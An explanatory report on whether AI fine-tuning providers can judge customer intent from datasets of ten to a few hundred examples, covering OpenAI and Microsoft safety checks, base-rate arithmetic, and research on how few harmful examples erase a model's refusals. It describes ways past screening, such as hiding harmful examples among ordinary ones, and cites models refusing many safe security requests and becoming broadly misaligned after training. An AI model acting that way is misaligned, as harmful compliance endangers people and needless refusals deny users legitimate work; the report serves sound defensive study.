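# Can providers screen very small fine-tuning datasets for harmful intent?

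## What is customer fine-tuning, and what do providers check?

Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing AI model on a smaller set of examples. It changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output, and this also affects how the model responds to requests that are not among the examples. Several companies that host AI models sell fine-tuning as a service. The customer uploads a file of examples, the provider trains its model on them, and the customer then sends requests to the customised model, which stays on the provider's computers. This service is usually called a fine-tuning API, after the application programming interface that the customer's software uses to reach it.

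Before releasing a model, providers train it to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with a crime. Fine-tuning can weaken that training, whether or not the customer intends it to. Providers therefore have reason to ask what each customer wants the new model for, but sometimes they have almost no evidence to judge by. OpenAI and Microsoft accept files with as few as ten examples. This report covers datasets of roughly ten to a few hundred texts, or five to twenty images where the service customises an image generator.

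### How fine-tuning works

A text example is a short sample conversation. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning*, the guide for customers of its Foundry platform, includes a file of ten examples for a chatbot named Clippy that gives correct answers sarcastically. Each example consists of an instruction that sets the chatbot's role, a user's question, and the answer the model should give. In one, the user asks who painted the Mona Lisa, and the answer correctly names Leonardo da Vinci but sarcastically calls him obscure. The customer puts one example on each line of a plain text file.

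During training, the software runs an example through the model and compares the model's predictions, word by word, with the answer in the file. It then shifts the weights slightly to make that answer more probable. An epoch is one complete pass through the file, so three epochs on the ten-example Clippy file would show the model thirty examples, counting repeats. Customers can set the number of epochs, the batch size (how many examples go into each shift of the weights) and a multiplier for how large the shifts are. Microsoft's automatic setting makes the batch 0.2% of the file, which is far less than one example when the file has ten, so presumably the weights shift after each example.

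A model trained for too many epochs starts to reproduce its examples instead of following the general pattern behind them, which is called overfitting. Partly for this reason, OpenAI and Microsoft save a checkpoint, a complete and usable copy of the model, at the end of each epoch and keep the last three.

Adjusting every weight of a large model takes a lot of computation, so Microsoft uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which takes less. LoRA keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added weights, called the adapter. Suppose one layer of a model has a table of weights *W* with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA adds to *W* the product of two smaller tables, *B* with 4,096 rows and 8 columns and *A* with 8 rows and 4,096 columns, so the layer computes with *W* + *BA*. Training adjusts only the 65,536 numbers in *A* and *B*, about 0.4% of the original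 count. The 8 is a design choice. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* calls the equivalent setting "adapter size" and advises that a larger adapter can handle more complex tasks but needs more examples and more time.

OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* sets a minimum of 10 examples, suggests starting with 50, and reports improvements with 50 to 100. Google recommends at least 100 to 500. Microsoft also requires at least 10 but recommends hundreds or thousands, because it considers ten too few to noticeably influence the model's responses. Microsoft says this in a passage on getting good results and gives no measurement of how ten examples affect a model's refusals, so the remark doesn't show that the smallest files are harmless. Weakening an existing habit, such as refusing harmful requests, may well take a different amount of data than teaching a new skill.

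Firms buy fine-tuning for ordinary reasons. Microsoft lists specialised vocabulary in fields such as medicine and law, a house style, strict output formats, compliance with company rules, and languages or dialects that the original training covered poorly. Fine-tuning can also cut costs by letting a small model take over work from a larger, slower one. According to Microsoft, the property company CoStar Group chose a small model from the French developer Mistral to run the high-volume search on Homes.com at lower cost than a frontier model. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* includes Cosine's coding assistant as a customer example. Microsoft also lists content moderation, where an honest customer's file has to contain examples of the abuse that the model is supposed to recognise.

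Training on a tiny dataset costs very little. Microsoft's prices start at $1.70 per million input tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The Clippy file has roughly 500 tokens, so even ten epochs at that rate would cost less than a cent. Hosting the finished model, which is billed by the hour, costs more.

### One job from upload to deployment

A provider can intervene at several points in the life of a fine-tuning job, and it has different evidence at each.

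A provider can first screen at the account level, by deciding who may submit fine-tuning jobs before any file exists. When a customer uploads a file, Microsoft's system automatically verifies that it has the right format and encoding and is smaller than 512 megabytes. Both the Clippy file and a file of instructions for making poison would pass these checks.

Data screening is any check of the uploaded examples before training. The standard tool is a content filter, a classifier that judges each example by its content. The provider can reject the file before spending anything on training.

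Training takes minutes to hours. Microsoft's customers can pause a job and use the resulting checkpoint, but only after Microsoft has completed its safety evaluations of that checkpoint. When a job finishes, the provider can run a post-training check, which is any test of the fine-tuned model before the customer may use it. Once the model is in service, the provider can filter requests and answers and monitor the account for signs of abuse, as both Microsoft and Google Cloud do.

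A small file limits the review of the training data much more than it limits the later checks. A ten-line file gives a reviewer only ten lines of evidence. Testers can ask the finished model ten thousand questions, but it is difficult to know which ones to ask. Monitoring in use provides the best evidence, the customer's actual requests, but by then the customer can already use the model.

### What OpenAI and Microsoft test

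After a job finishes, OpenAI assesses the new model in 13 safety categories. Each has a pass threshold. If too many of the evaluated examples in a category fail, OpenAI blocks the model from deployment and notifies the customer which categories fell short. Microsoft's scheme is coarser. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, a page from the period when GPT-4 and GPT-4o were the company's most advanced tunable models, has four categories. Side by side, and grouped by subject, the two lists look like this:

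| Subject | OpenAI's categories | Microsoft's categories |
|---|---|---|
| Hate and harassment | hate; hate/threatening; harassment/threatening | hate and fairness |
| Self-harm | self-harm/instructions; self-harm/intent | self-harm |
| Sexual content | sexual; sexual/minors | sexual |
| Violence | violence | violence |
| Help with illicit acts | illicit | no separate category |
| Other breaches of policy | advice; propaganda; sensitive; highly-sensitive | no separate category |

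The lists differ most in the last two rows. A model that readily explained how to commit fraud would fall under OpenAI's "illicit" category but wouldn't clearly fit any of Microsoft's four. OpenAI's list is longer, but OpenAI defines "advice", "propaganda" and the two "sensitive" categories essentially as material that violates its policies, so customers have to guess what the test contains.

Both companies sort the model's answers by subject, and neither list has a category for the customer's purpose. A clinic whose harmless file happened to weaken the model's refusals would receive the same notice as a customer who set out to weaken them. OpenAI advises both to add training data and try again, and it recommends its Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, as a source of suitable examples. This is reasonable treatment for the clinic, and it means that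 a block shows only that the provider rejected one version of a model, without determining what the customer intended.

Microsoft describes two stages of checks, where OpenAI's guide describes one. In the first, data evaluation, a classifier examines the training file for the four kinds of harm. If it detects harmful content above a set severity, the job fails before training starts, and the customer receives a message that names the categories but not the offending lines. In the second, model evaluation, Microsoft's software simulates a conversation with the fine-tuned model and measures how often its answers are harmful. If the rate is higher than Microsoft considers acceptable, the customer cannot deploy the model. Customers cannot change the thresholds at either stage, even if they have arranged looser content filters for ordinary use. Microsoft does not charge for a job that fails either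 evaluation.

The difference between these two rules matters for a file of ten examples. Microsoft judges the finished model by a rate, which it can estimate as precisely as it likes by asking the model more questions. It judges the data by severity. Read literally, that rule means one sufficiently severe example is enough to reject the file, though Microsoft gives no number.

Microsoft runs these evaluations in a private workspace for each customer, does not store training data in connection with them, and logs only the verdict, "deployable" or "not deployable". It repeats the verdict-only rule for fine-tuned models in its current privacy documentation. This promise is attractive to a hospital or a bank, but without a record of the test answers behind a verdict, Microsoft would find it hard to review past cases and establish how many of its blocks were mistakes, unless it ran separate trials.

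OpenAI also screens the data, although its fine-tuning guide doesn't explain how. The evidence is an error message that customers posted after the company rejected their files. It gives two possible grounds: that the file "contains too many examples that violate OpenAI's usage policies", or that it tries to produce a model whose outputs would violate them. The first ground implies some count or proportion, while the second is closer to a judgment about the file's purpose.

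### Complaints about blocked files

The same customers believe the screening makes mistakes. In *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one of them reports running every example through the company's public moderation tool, a content filter that anyone can call. The tool flagged hardly anything, but OpenAI still rejected the file. A second user reported the same experience. In another thread, *Fine-tuning blocked*, the customer who started it had a dataset that OpenAI accepted for training the older GPT-3.5 but refused for GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and their smaller versions. This customer had also tried the public tool, which flagged nothing even with the threshold set at a score of 0.001. Another user in the thread complained that a dataset they had built carefully was blocked a month later.

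These anecdotes are limited evidence, because outsiders cannot see the files, people whose jobs went through have no reason to post, and a customer with something to hide would also describe the data as clean. They do suggest that OpenAI's screening is not just the public moderation tool applied line by line, since a file with no flags should then pass for every model. The company may use a stricter filter for fine-tuning, look at something besides the content of single examples, or apply standards that depend on the model and the date. Any of these policies could be sensible, but they all leave an honest customer unable to predict whether a file will pass.

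To judge how well the screening works, outsiders would need its detection rate (the share of harmful fine-tuning jobs it flags) and its false positive rate (the share of legitimate jobs it flags). No provider is known to publish either rate, and OpenAI and Microsoft also do not publish their threshold values. Providers have a good reason to keep thresholds and test questions secret, because a customer with bad intentions could use them to prepare. It is less obvious how an overall false positive rate would help such a customer.

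The missing numbers matter because customers fine-tune so many models. OpenAI opened fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 in August 2023. Eight months later, OpenAI's *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024) reported that thousands of organisations had trained hundreds of thousands of models. At that volume, a false positive rate of 1% would block thousands of legitimate jobs, and no provider could have people read every file.

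Rules based on a proportion also work poorly for small files. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 1% of innocent examples, with each error independent of the others, and a provider rejects any file in which more than 5% of the examples are flagged. A file of 500 innocent examples will have about five false flags and would need 26 to be rejected, which will almost never happen. A file of ten innocent examples is rejected if it has even one false flag, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or nearly 10%. The provider could instead tolerate a fixed number of flags, say two, but then a customer could include two openly harmful examples in a file of ten and still pass. With so few examples, any threshold will either reject too many innocent files or allow too many harmful examples, and only a better filter reduces both kinds of error.

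### OpenAI's withdrawal, and who still offers the service

OpenAI is now phasing out customer fine-tuning, on a schedule published in its *Deprecations*. From May 7, 2026, organisations that had never run a fine-tuning job could no longer create one. From July 2, 2026, the same applied to organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. From January 6, 2027, the remaining active customers will no longer be able to start new jobs.

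Existing fine-tuned models keep running until OpenAI retires the model they are based on, which will happen soon for most of them. OpenAI's shutdown date for fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 nano was October 23, 2026. According to OpenAI's latest schedule, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini will shut down on January 14, 2027, along with their fine-tuned versions. After that date, none of the three models in OpenAI's guide to supervised fine-tuning will be available.

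OpenAI explained the withdrawal in an email to developers, quoted in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026). The company said that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better than their predecessors did, and that "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster", so it sees fewer uses that call for fine-tuning. This reason is commercial, and the quoted lines do not mention misuse, so the withdrawal should not be read as an admission that screening had failed.

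Even without OpenAI, the question of how to handle tiny datasets remains, because other companies still offer fine-tuning, in some cases of OpenAI's models. As of May 2026, Microsoft offered fine-tuning of GPT-4o, the GPT-4.1 family and the reasoning model o4-mini, with GPT-5 in a private preview. It also offered fine-tuning of four open-weight models: Ministral-3B, Qwen-32B, Llama 3.3 70B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Microsoft extended training of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini for its existing customers, and hundreds of customers use fine-tuned versions of the two models, according to a Microsoft Foundry blog post, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026).

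Google offers fine-tuning of Gemini models, including Gemini 3.5 Flash. Google Cloud's guide covers the process from uploading the data to trying out the tuned model, but does not describe a harmful-content check on the data or a safety test that the model must pass before use. An optional evaluation after training scores qualities that the customer selects, such as fluency. Google may well run checks that the guide does not describe. It does document filters that apply when the model is in service. According to Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters*, these block harmful output without directly influencing how the model behaves. They would not restore refusals that a model had lost in fine-tuning, so they would have to catch each harmful answer.

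Sawers reports that Amazon also lets business customers of its Bedrock platform fine-tune Claude, the model family of the AI company Anthropic.

Thinking Machines sells a rather different product, Tinker, which launched in private beta in October 2025 and fine-tunes models with public weights using LoRA adapters. According to InfoQ's *Thinking Machines Releases Tinker API for Flexible Model Fine-Tuning*, customers build their own training procedure from low-level commands. One of these commands runs a batch of data through the model and calculates how the weights should change. The article does not cover safety checks.

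This design fits poorly with the checks at OpenAI and Microsoft, which require a complete file to inspect before training begins. If the customer's program sends the examples a batch at a time, the provider may not have the whole dataset until training ends, and would have to screen fragments even smaller than ten examples. Refusing a customer is also less effective when the model's weights are public, because a customer with suitable hardware can download them and train the model independently.

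## What can a few examples reveal about a customer's intent?

Even with the complete file before training starts, a provider has to decide what to look for. "Harmful data" can mean three things. The content may be harmful, as when an example contains a threat or instructions for making a poison. The effect may be harmful, meaning that a model trained on the file answers dangerous requests it used to refuse. Or the customer may intend harm, whatever the file contains. OpenAI's rejection message mixes all three in one sentence, giving the reason as either too many violating examples or an attempt to create violating outputs.

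### Content, effect and intent

Content, effect and intent do not always go together, as some invented cases show:

| Case | Harmful content? | Harmful effect? | Harmful intent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer uploads instructions for making poison, to get a model that gives such instructions | yes | yes | yes |
| A moderation team uploads abusive messages to train a classifier | yes | usually not | no |
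| A customer uploads openly harmful examples, but the trained model still refuses harmful requests | yes | no | yes |
| A clinic's ordinary file happens to weaken the model's refusals | no | yes | no |
| A customer picks ordinary-looking examples because they weaken refusals | no | yes | yes |
| A fraudster trains a model to write like a bank's customer service | no | not on a test of refusals | yes |

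Microsoft's data evaluation is a test of content, and its model evaluation is a test of effect. Neither is a test of intent.

Real jobs can also differ in intent alone. For *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) used attacks from earlier research to train eight harmful models through OpenAI's fine-tuning API, so that they could test a way of catching such jobs. An attacker could have uploaded the same files and received much the same models, so a provider would have had to know who the researchers were to tell their jobs from an attacker's.

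The same code can also have different effects depending on the context around it. According to *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), earlier work by Betley and colleagues found that models trained on examples of insecure code became broadly misaligned, giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Adding an educational context to the same examples prevented this. The models still wrote insecure code about as often, and a short instruction about teaching a cybersecurity class brought back some of the misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that misalignment returned in a similar way on some questions in versions of GPT-4.1, but not in versions of GPT-4o. A filter that looks only for dangerous code would treat the two datasets alike. Even people who know the full background can find the educational dataset hard to judge. Egler and colleagues counted it as a legitimate job, but conceded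 that someone could use the resulting model as a source of code exploits.

### Honest customers with harmful text

The moderation team in the table has real counterparts. In a question on Microsoft's support forum, *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI* ("RAI" stands for responsible AI), Ayala (2025) described an organisation building a classifier. Microsoft had already approved the organisation to modify the content filters on its deployed models, but the fine-tuning job still failed because Microsoft's check flagged 70 lines for violence. Ayala wrote that the classifier needed those lines.

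According to the error message, the 70 lines were in the validation file, which is used to measure the model's progress. The model is not trained on that file, so the flagged lines themselves couldn't have made it more violent, although the training file presumably contained similar ones. The earlier approval made no difference because customers cannot change the thresholds of this check.

OpenAI's customers report the same trouble. In *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system*, a thread on the company's forum, an academic who studies political discourse says OpenAI rejected a file containing crude language. Support staff suggested removing the problematic examples, but the academic objected that the model would no longer be comparable. The academic then tried SemEval 2018, a public set of tweets for testing whether software can recognise a writer's stance, and OpenAI blocked that too. Another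 user in the thread says the filter makes it "effectively impossible" to train on moderation examples. In *Model Tuning API restricts content with no appeal*, the blocked project is a personal therapy assistant. A Microsoft customer in *OpenAI Finetuning failed RAI checks, but moderation API didn't* suspected that film and television dialogue in the training data had caused the failure.

These are established uses. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning use cases* lists enforcing content moderation policies among the things customers can train a model to do. Reinforcement fine-tuning trains a model on grades for its own answers instead of giving it answers to copy. One such customer, SafetyKit, helps marketplaces and payment platforms detect fraud and prohibited content (OpenAI, 2025). VentureBeat's *You can now fine-tune your enterprise's own version of OpenAI's o4-mini* reports that reinforcement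 fine-tuning raised SafetyKit's F1 score from 86% to 90%. F1 combines the share of violations that a classifier catches with the share of its flags that are correct.

In many such files, the position of the harmful text indicates what the model will learn. A moderation example usually has the abusive message in the user's question and a label such as "violent" in the answer. Training makes the answer more probable, so the model learns to produce labels, whereas it would learn to produce abuse if the abuse were in the answer. A filter that scores each example as one block of text would miss this difference, but a person reading ten lines would probably notice it at once.

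The position of the text does not always reveal the customer's intent, though. A moderation team with too few examples of abuse may want a model that writes realistic ones for training a classifier, and its fine-tuning file could look exactly like a harasser's.

Researchers who publish dangerous material for defensive purposes have the same problem. *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (2026) collects 1,554 requests for malicious code, which could train a model to refuse if paired with refusals or to comply if paired with working code. Its terms of use prohibit training models to produce more malicious code. *Code as a Weapon* (2026) describes a similar collection and also requires manual approval of each person who wants access. Both safeguards depend on who the users are and what they promise, because everyone receives the same requests.

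Prosecutors in England and Wales also look beyond the material itself when they deal with hacking tools. The Crown Prosecution Service's guidance, *Computer Misuse Act*, states that possession alone is not an offence and that the prosecution has to prove intent. When someone is charged with supplying a tool likely to help in a crime, prosecutors consider whether the tool is widely used for legitimate purposes, and whether the supplier gave it to a vetted list of security professionals or posted it openly. A provider can refuse a customer on much weaker evidence than a conviction requires. But most of these facts are about how the tool is used and distributed, and a ten-line file contains few facts of that kind.

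### How much a suspicious file should change the odds

Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability, gives the right way to update an opinion on new evidence. In its odds form it is a single multiplication:

posterior odds of malice = prior odds of malice × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that the customer is malicious before anyone opens the file. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the customer is malicious, divided by its probability if the customer is honest. The posterior odds are the odds that the customer is malicious, given the evidence.

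Suppose, for illustration, that 1 customer in 1,000 is malicious, and that a file contains something 500 times more likely to come from a malicious customer than from an honest one. The prior odds that the customer is malicious are 1 to 999. Multiplying by 500 gives odds of 500 to 999, which is a probability of 500/1,499, or about 33%, so the customer is still about twice as likely to be honest as malicious.

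Suppose a provider has 1,000 malicious customers and 999,000 honest ones. If half of the malicious customers and one in 1,000 of the honest ones upload a file like this, the provider will receive 500 such files from malicious customers and 999 from honest ones.

The answer depends heavily on the prior, the share of customers who are malicious. The same evidence would put the chance that this customer is malicious at about 83% if that share were 1 in 100, and at about 5% if it were 1 in 10,000. No provider is known to publish an estimate of the share, and one would be hard to make because providers learn of malicious customers only by catching them. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) describes the same effect in software that detects AI-written essays. If a detector has a 5% false positive rate and 1% of essays are AI-written, only about 16% of its flags are correct, compared with 95% when AI-written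 essays are much more common.

Security engineers have known for decades that when attacks are rare, even an accurate detector can raise many false alarms. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a computer network that produces a million log records a day, about 20 of them from intruders. If a detector caught all 20 and wrongly flagged only one innocent record in 100,000, a third of its alarms would still be false. Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for such systems, and suspected that staff who saw mostly false alarms would soon ignore every alarm.

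A likelihood ratio of 500 is also optimistic for most checks. The ratio for a flag is the check's detection rate divided by its false positive rate. Egler and colleagues achieved 56.2% detection at a 1% false positive rate, which gives a ratio of about 56 and would raise a prior of 1 in 1,000 to only about 5%. The ratio may be lower for openly abusive text, because honest customers upload it too. If half of malicious customers and 2% of honest ones uploaded such text (again, invented figures), the ratio would be 25 and the same prior would rise to about 2.4%.

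A provider still shouldn't ignore a 33% chance of malice. If the possible harm is a model that helps people make weapons, a much smaller probability could justify a closer look or even a refusal. But it would be a mistake to treat the customer as a proven attacker, for example by closing the account.

### Ten examples from one template

Ten suspicious examples would be far more convincing than one if they were independent. If each were twice as likely to come from a malicious customer as from a benign one, the ten together would have a likelihood ratio of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, enough to turn a prior of 1 in 1,000 into slightly better than even odds.

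Real examples in a tiny dataset are seldom independent, because the customer has one task in mind, writes one example, and then varies it. Under Bayes' rule, the likelihood ratio for each example must therefore be calculated given the earlier ones. After one sarcastic answer about the Mona Lisa, a reader of Microsoft's Clippy file expects more sarcastic answers about well-known facts, whether the customer is honest or malicious, so the later examples have ratios close to 1.

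In the extreme case of ten copies, the combined ratio stays at 2, and the chance of malice is about 0.2%. If each later example were slightly informative, with a ratio of 1.1, the combined ratio would be 2 × 1.1⁹, or about 4.7, and the chance of malice would still be below 0.5%. A reviewer who feels more certain with each of ten versions of the same question is counting the same evidence repeatedly.

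Ten examples that share a template can still reveal a customer's intent through the details that differ between them, such as when each one names a different real person as a target.

Evidence from a different source is usually more useful than another variation. *Business Compromise Detection with Agentic AI and LLM-driven Knowledge Discovery* (2026) describes an AI agent that reviews advertising accounts for signs that someone has taken them over, including the age of the web domain an advertisement leads to, payment patterns and the account's history. *Magnet* (2026) looks for misuse by adding up what a user has obtained from an AI model over many sessions, since each session may look harmless on its own. A provider could similarly examine a customer's fine-tuning jobs together, although a new customer with one ten-line file has no history to examine.

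### Filtering small and large files

A small file is in some ways easier to screen than a large one. For example, a hypothetical content filter might catch only half of openly harmful examples and wrongly flag 0.1% of innocent ones, with independent errors.

If all ten examples in a file are openly harmful, the filter misses all of them with probability 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. So a mediocre filter is enough to catch a customer who doesn't try to disguise the examples. An innocent ten-line file gets at least one false flag with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or about 1%. An innocent file of 10,000 lines will get about ten false flags, and has less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of getting none.

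For the ten-line file, a flag is about 100 times more likely if the contents are openly harmful than if they are innocent. For the 10,000-line file, finding at least one flag is almost no evidence of harm, because nearly every file of that size has one, so the provider would have to count the flags. If someone had hidden ten harmful lines among the 10,000, the filter would flag about five of them along with ten innocent ones, and a reviewer would have to tell them apart.

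The 0.1% chance of missing the whole file assumes that the filter's errors on the ten examples are independent, but a shared template makes them correlated. A filter that misses one example may well miss the nine variations of it. In the worst case, it catches all ten or none, and the chance of missing the whole file rises to 50%. A template also makes an honest customer's file less likely to contain any false flags, but when the filter does make a mistake, it may flag all ten lines, which looks much worse than a single error.

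Real filters also vary more in accuracy than the imaginary one. OpenAI's *Omni moderation information for developers* reports the accuracy of the company's public moderation filter for each category, measured as the area under the precision-recall curve. This score summarises how well a filter finds harmful text without flagging innocent text, and a perfect filter scores 1. The filter scored 0.950 on sexual content but 0.637 on threatening harassment and 0.673 on instructions for self-harm.

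The false-flag rate also depends on the data. When Egler and colleagues ran the filter on HelpSteer, an ordinary public dataset for training helpful assistants, it flagged 10.75% of the lines, including a musing on why people fear death. At that rate, ten lines drawn at random would include at least one flagged line about 68% of the time, compared with 1% in the imaginary case. For one of their attacks, the researchers hid a small number of harmful examples among HelpSteer lines, and the filter flagged none of the harmful ones.

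This arithmetic applies to openly harmful examples. If a malicious customer's examples look ordinary, the filter flags them no more often than it flags anyone else's. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and the provider learns nothing about the customer from the check.

### Reading the whole file

A provider can also have a person or an AI model read all of a tiny file, which would be impractical for a person if the file had 10,000 lines. Egler and colleagues found that an audit by an AI agent, which read examples and questioned the model, took several minutes and cost about $1, less than 1% of the $120 they paid for an average fine-tuning job. Training on a file the size of the Clippy file costs less than a cent, so the audit would cost at least a hundred times as much as the training, but a small fixed fee would cover it.

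Reviewers can read every example and still disagree. In *CyberDualEval*, Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026) asked three security experts to rate requests for a proof of concept, a minimal demonstration that a software flaw is real. Defenders use these demonstrations to confirm and fix flaws, but attackers can develop some of them into working attacks. The experts rated how much of an attacker's work each demonstration would complete, on a scale from 1 to 4. Two experts gave the same rating in 52.5% of comparisons. They agreed on whether the rating was "safe" or "risky" in 82.4%, so they disagreed on this basic verdict in about one comparison in six. The experts had detailed guidelines and judged only how useful the material would be to an attacker, which should be easier than judging a stranger's motives.

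AI models also have trouble telling safe requests from risky ones. Of the seven closed models (those whose weights are not public) that Saebo and colleagues tested, five refused every risky request but also refused between 28% and 62% of the safe ones. The other two complied with some risky requests and were poor at telling low-risk demonstrations from high-risk ones. A provider that screened files with one of the first five might therefore reject many honest security firms.

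In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing intent directly. They wrote 115 sets of requests, each with a benign, an ambiguous and a malicious version of the same task. Human annotators accepted nearly all the versions as valid examples of the intended type, so people can recognise intent when the wording makes it clear. Small changes to the wording of the ambiguous versions often moved a model's answer from safe to unsafe.

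This is encouraging only for files that contain such wording. The intent in these requests comes from how the user frames the task, and many training examples have no framing. The benchmark also measures how models answer requests, not how well anyone can infer a customer's purpose from a training file. No published study appears to have measured the latter. Doing so would require files from real customers whose motives the researchers knew, but the harmful jobs in existing experiments come from researchers playing the attacker.

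Comparing the material with a declared purpose could carry over to fine-tuning datasets. *SKILLLITE* (2026) does this for agent skills, which are packages of instructions that add an ability to an AI agent. It uses a language model to infer what a skill is supposed to do, then checks whether each suspicious behaviour is necessary for that. Its instructions state that a security-sensitive capability alone does not imply malice.

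A fine-tuning provider could ask customers to state their purpose, then check the file against it. Ten examples are enough to expose a clear mismatch, such as a supposed bookshop assistant that explains how to pick locks. A match is much weaker evidence of honesty, because a fraudster claiming to be a bank could upload the same ten polite replies about lost bank cards that a real bank would.

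## Can a small, harmless-looking dataset make a model harmful?

Reading a fine-tuning file, including to compare it with its stated purpose, protects a provider only if data that look harmless also have harmless effects. Since 2023, researchers have found several kinds of data that look harmless but have harmful effects. Some need only ten examples to cause harm, but others have done so only with thousands, and many published warnings don't separate the two.

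### The 2023 experiments

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, through the company's fine-tuning API, and a small chat version of Llama 2, a Meta model with public weights. Both models were current at the time. The researchers drew sets of 10, 50 and 100 examples from a public collection of harmful conversations. Each example paired a harmful request with an answer that complied with it. They trained each model for five epochs.

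To measure the effect, they wrote 330 new harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta and OpenAI prohibit. GPT-4 rated every answer from 1 to 5, where 5 is the most harmful. The usual measure in this field is the harmful response rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing. Here it is the share of answers that GPT-4 rated 5:

| Harmful training examples | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 2 |
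|---|---|---|
| none | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 88.8% | 50.0% |
| 50 | 87.0% | 80.3% |
| 100 | 91.8% | 80.0% |

Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples made it nearly as harmful as training it on a hundred, and cost less than $0.20. The fine-tuned models largely stopped refusing the test requests, none of which were in the training data, so they had not simply memorised ten bad answers.

OpenAI's data screening did not stop any of these jobs. When the researchers ran the 100 examples through the company's public moderation tool, it flagged 17% of the requests and 21% of the answers. But GPT-4, used as a judge, gave all 100 the worst possible score. A more capable screening model would have caught these files, so this part of the study shows that the filter was weak and provides little evidence about the limits of screening.

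In the same paper, the researchers also trained both models for one epoch on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions and answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmful response rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8% with Alpaca and from 4.5% to 23.9% with Dolly. Llama 2's rose from below 1% to 16.1% with Alpaca and 12.1% with Dolly. Such a rise after fine-tuning is called safety degradation, whether or not anyone intended it. The models complied more often with requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than with other harmful requests. Neither dataset is small, though, as Alpaca has about 52,000 examples and Dolly about 15,000.

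Openly harmful data work just as well on newer models. In *Attack via Overfitting*, Xie, Song and Luo (2025) trained ten models on such data as a baseline, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and measured harmful response rates between 95% and 99% on all of them. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained two Llama 3 models and a Qwen3 model on an openly harmful dataset. On a scale from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (explicit help), the trained models averaged between 4.6 and 4.7 on one standard set of harmful requests and between 3.2 and 4.0 on two others. The newer findings on ordinary data are more mixed, and are easier to interpret with some idea of why refusals are so fragile.

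### Why so few examples are enough

Developers first train a language model to predict enormous amounts of text, then teach it to refuse harmful requests using far less data. Several lines of evidence suggest that this later training changes the model's behaviour only superficially and leaves its abilities mostly unchanged.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that safety training mostly affects the first few words of an answer. Llama 2 began 96.1% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". A version without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but that rate fell to 2.1% when the researchers started each of its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". A model trained only to predict text already tends to continue those words with a refusal, so safety training can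 succeed by making the opening likely and changing little else. A word-by-word comparison of the predictions made by the versions with and without safety training also found that the differences were concentrated at the start of the answer.

Fine-tuning puts the most pressure on exactly these words. For an answer consisting of the tokens *y*₁, *y*₂, …, *y*ₙ, training tries to reduce a quantity called the loss:

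loss = −Σ log p(*y*ₜ | request, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁)

Each term is large if the model gave that token a low probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safe model gives the first word of a compliant answer a probability of 0.001 and each later word a probability of 0.9, because the rest of an answer is fairly predictable once it has begun. The first word then adds 6.9 to the loss and each later word about 0.1, so the first word counts as much as about 65 later words combined. In a real run with 100 harmful examples, the loss and the resulting gradients, which determine how the weights change, were largest for the first few tokens. Llama 2's harmful response rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two weight updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

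A tiny file produces enough adjustments to the model's weights because training goes through it repeatedly. In the 2023 experiment, Llama 2 processed all ten examples as one batch, so five epochs meant five adjustments, and the rate still reached 50%. If a service adjusts the weights after every example, as Microsoft's automatic setting presumably does for a file this small, five epochs produce fifty adjustments. The effects of ten harmful examples also add up because they all push the model from refusing to answering, while the effects of ten examples on unrelated tasks would partly cancel out.

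The layer also seems to be thin inside the network. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, gave Llama 3.1 extra safety training and then trained it on 100 ordinary examples, after which it answered most harmful requests. They looked at its activations, the numbers a model computes while it processes an input. The signal that normally leads to a refusal was still there, but a stronger signal in favour of answering overrode it in the last layers. When they replaced the final layer's activations with those from before the ordinary training, they recovered 96.9% of the model's original preference for refusing.

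Guo and colleagues also brought the rate back to 0% with ten safety examples. Ten examples seem too few to have taught a model from scratch to recognise every kind of harmful request. More likely, the model could still recognise them and only had to relearn how to respond.

These two explanations are compatible, since one concerns the position in the answer and the other the depth in the network. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), a paper on building safety into earlier training, lists other findings that support them, including that a single direction in a model's activations can control whether it refuses.

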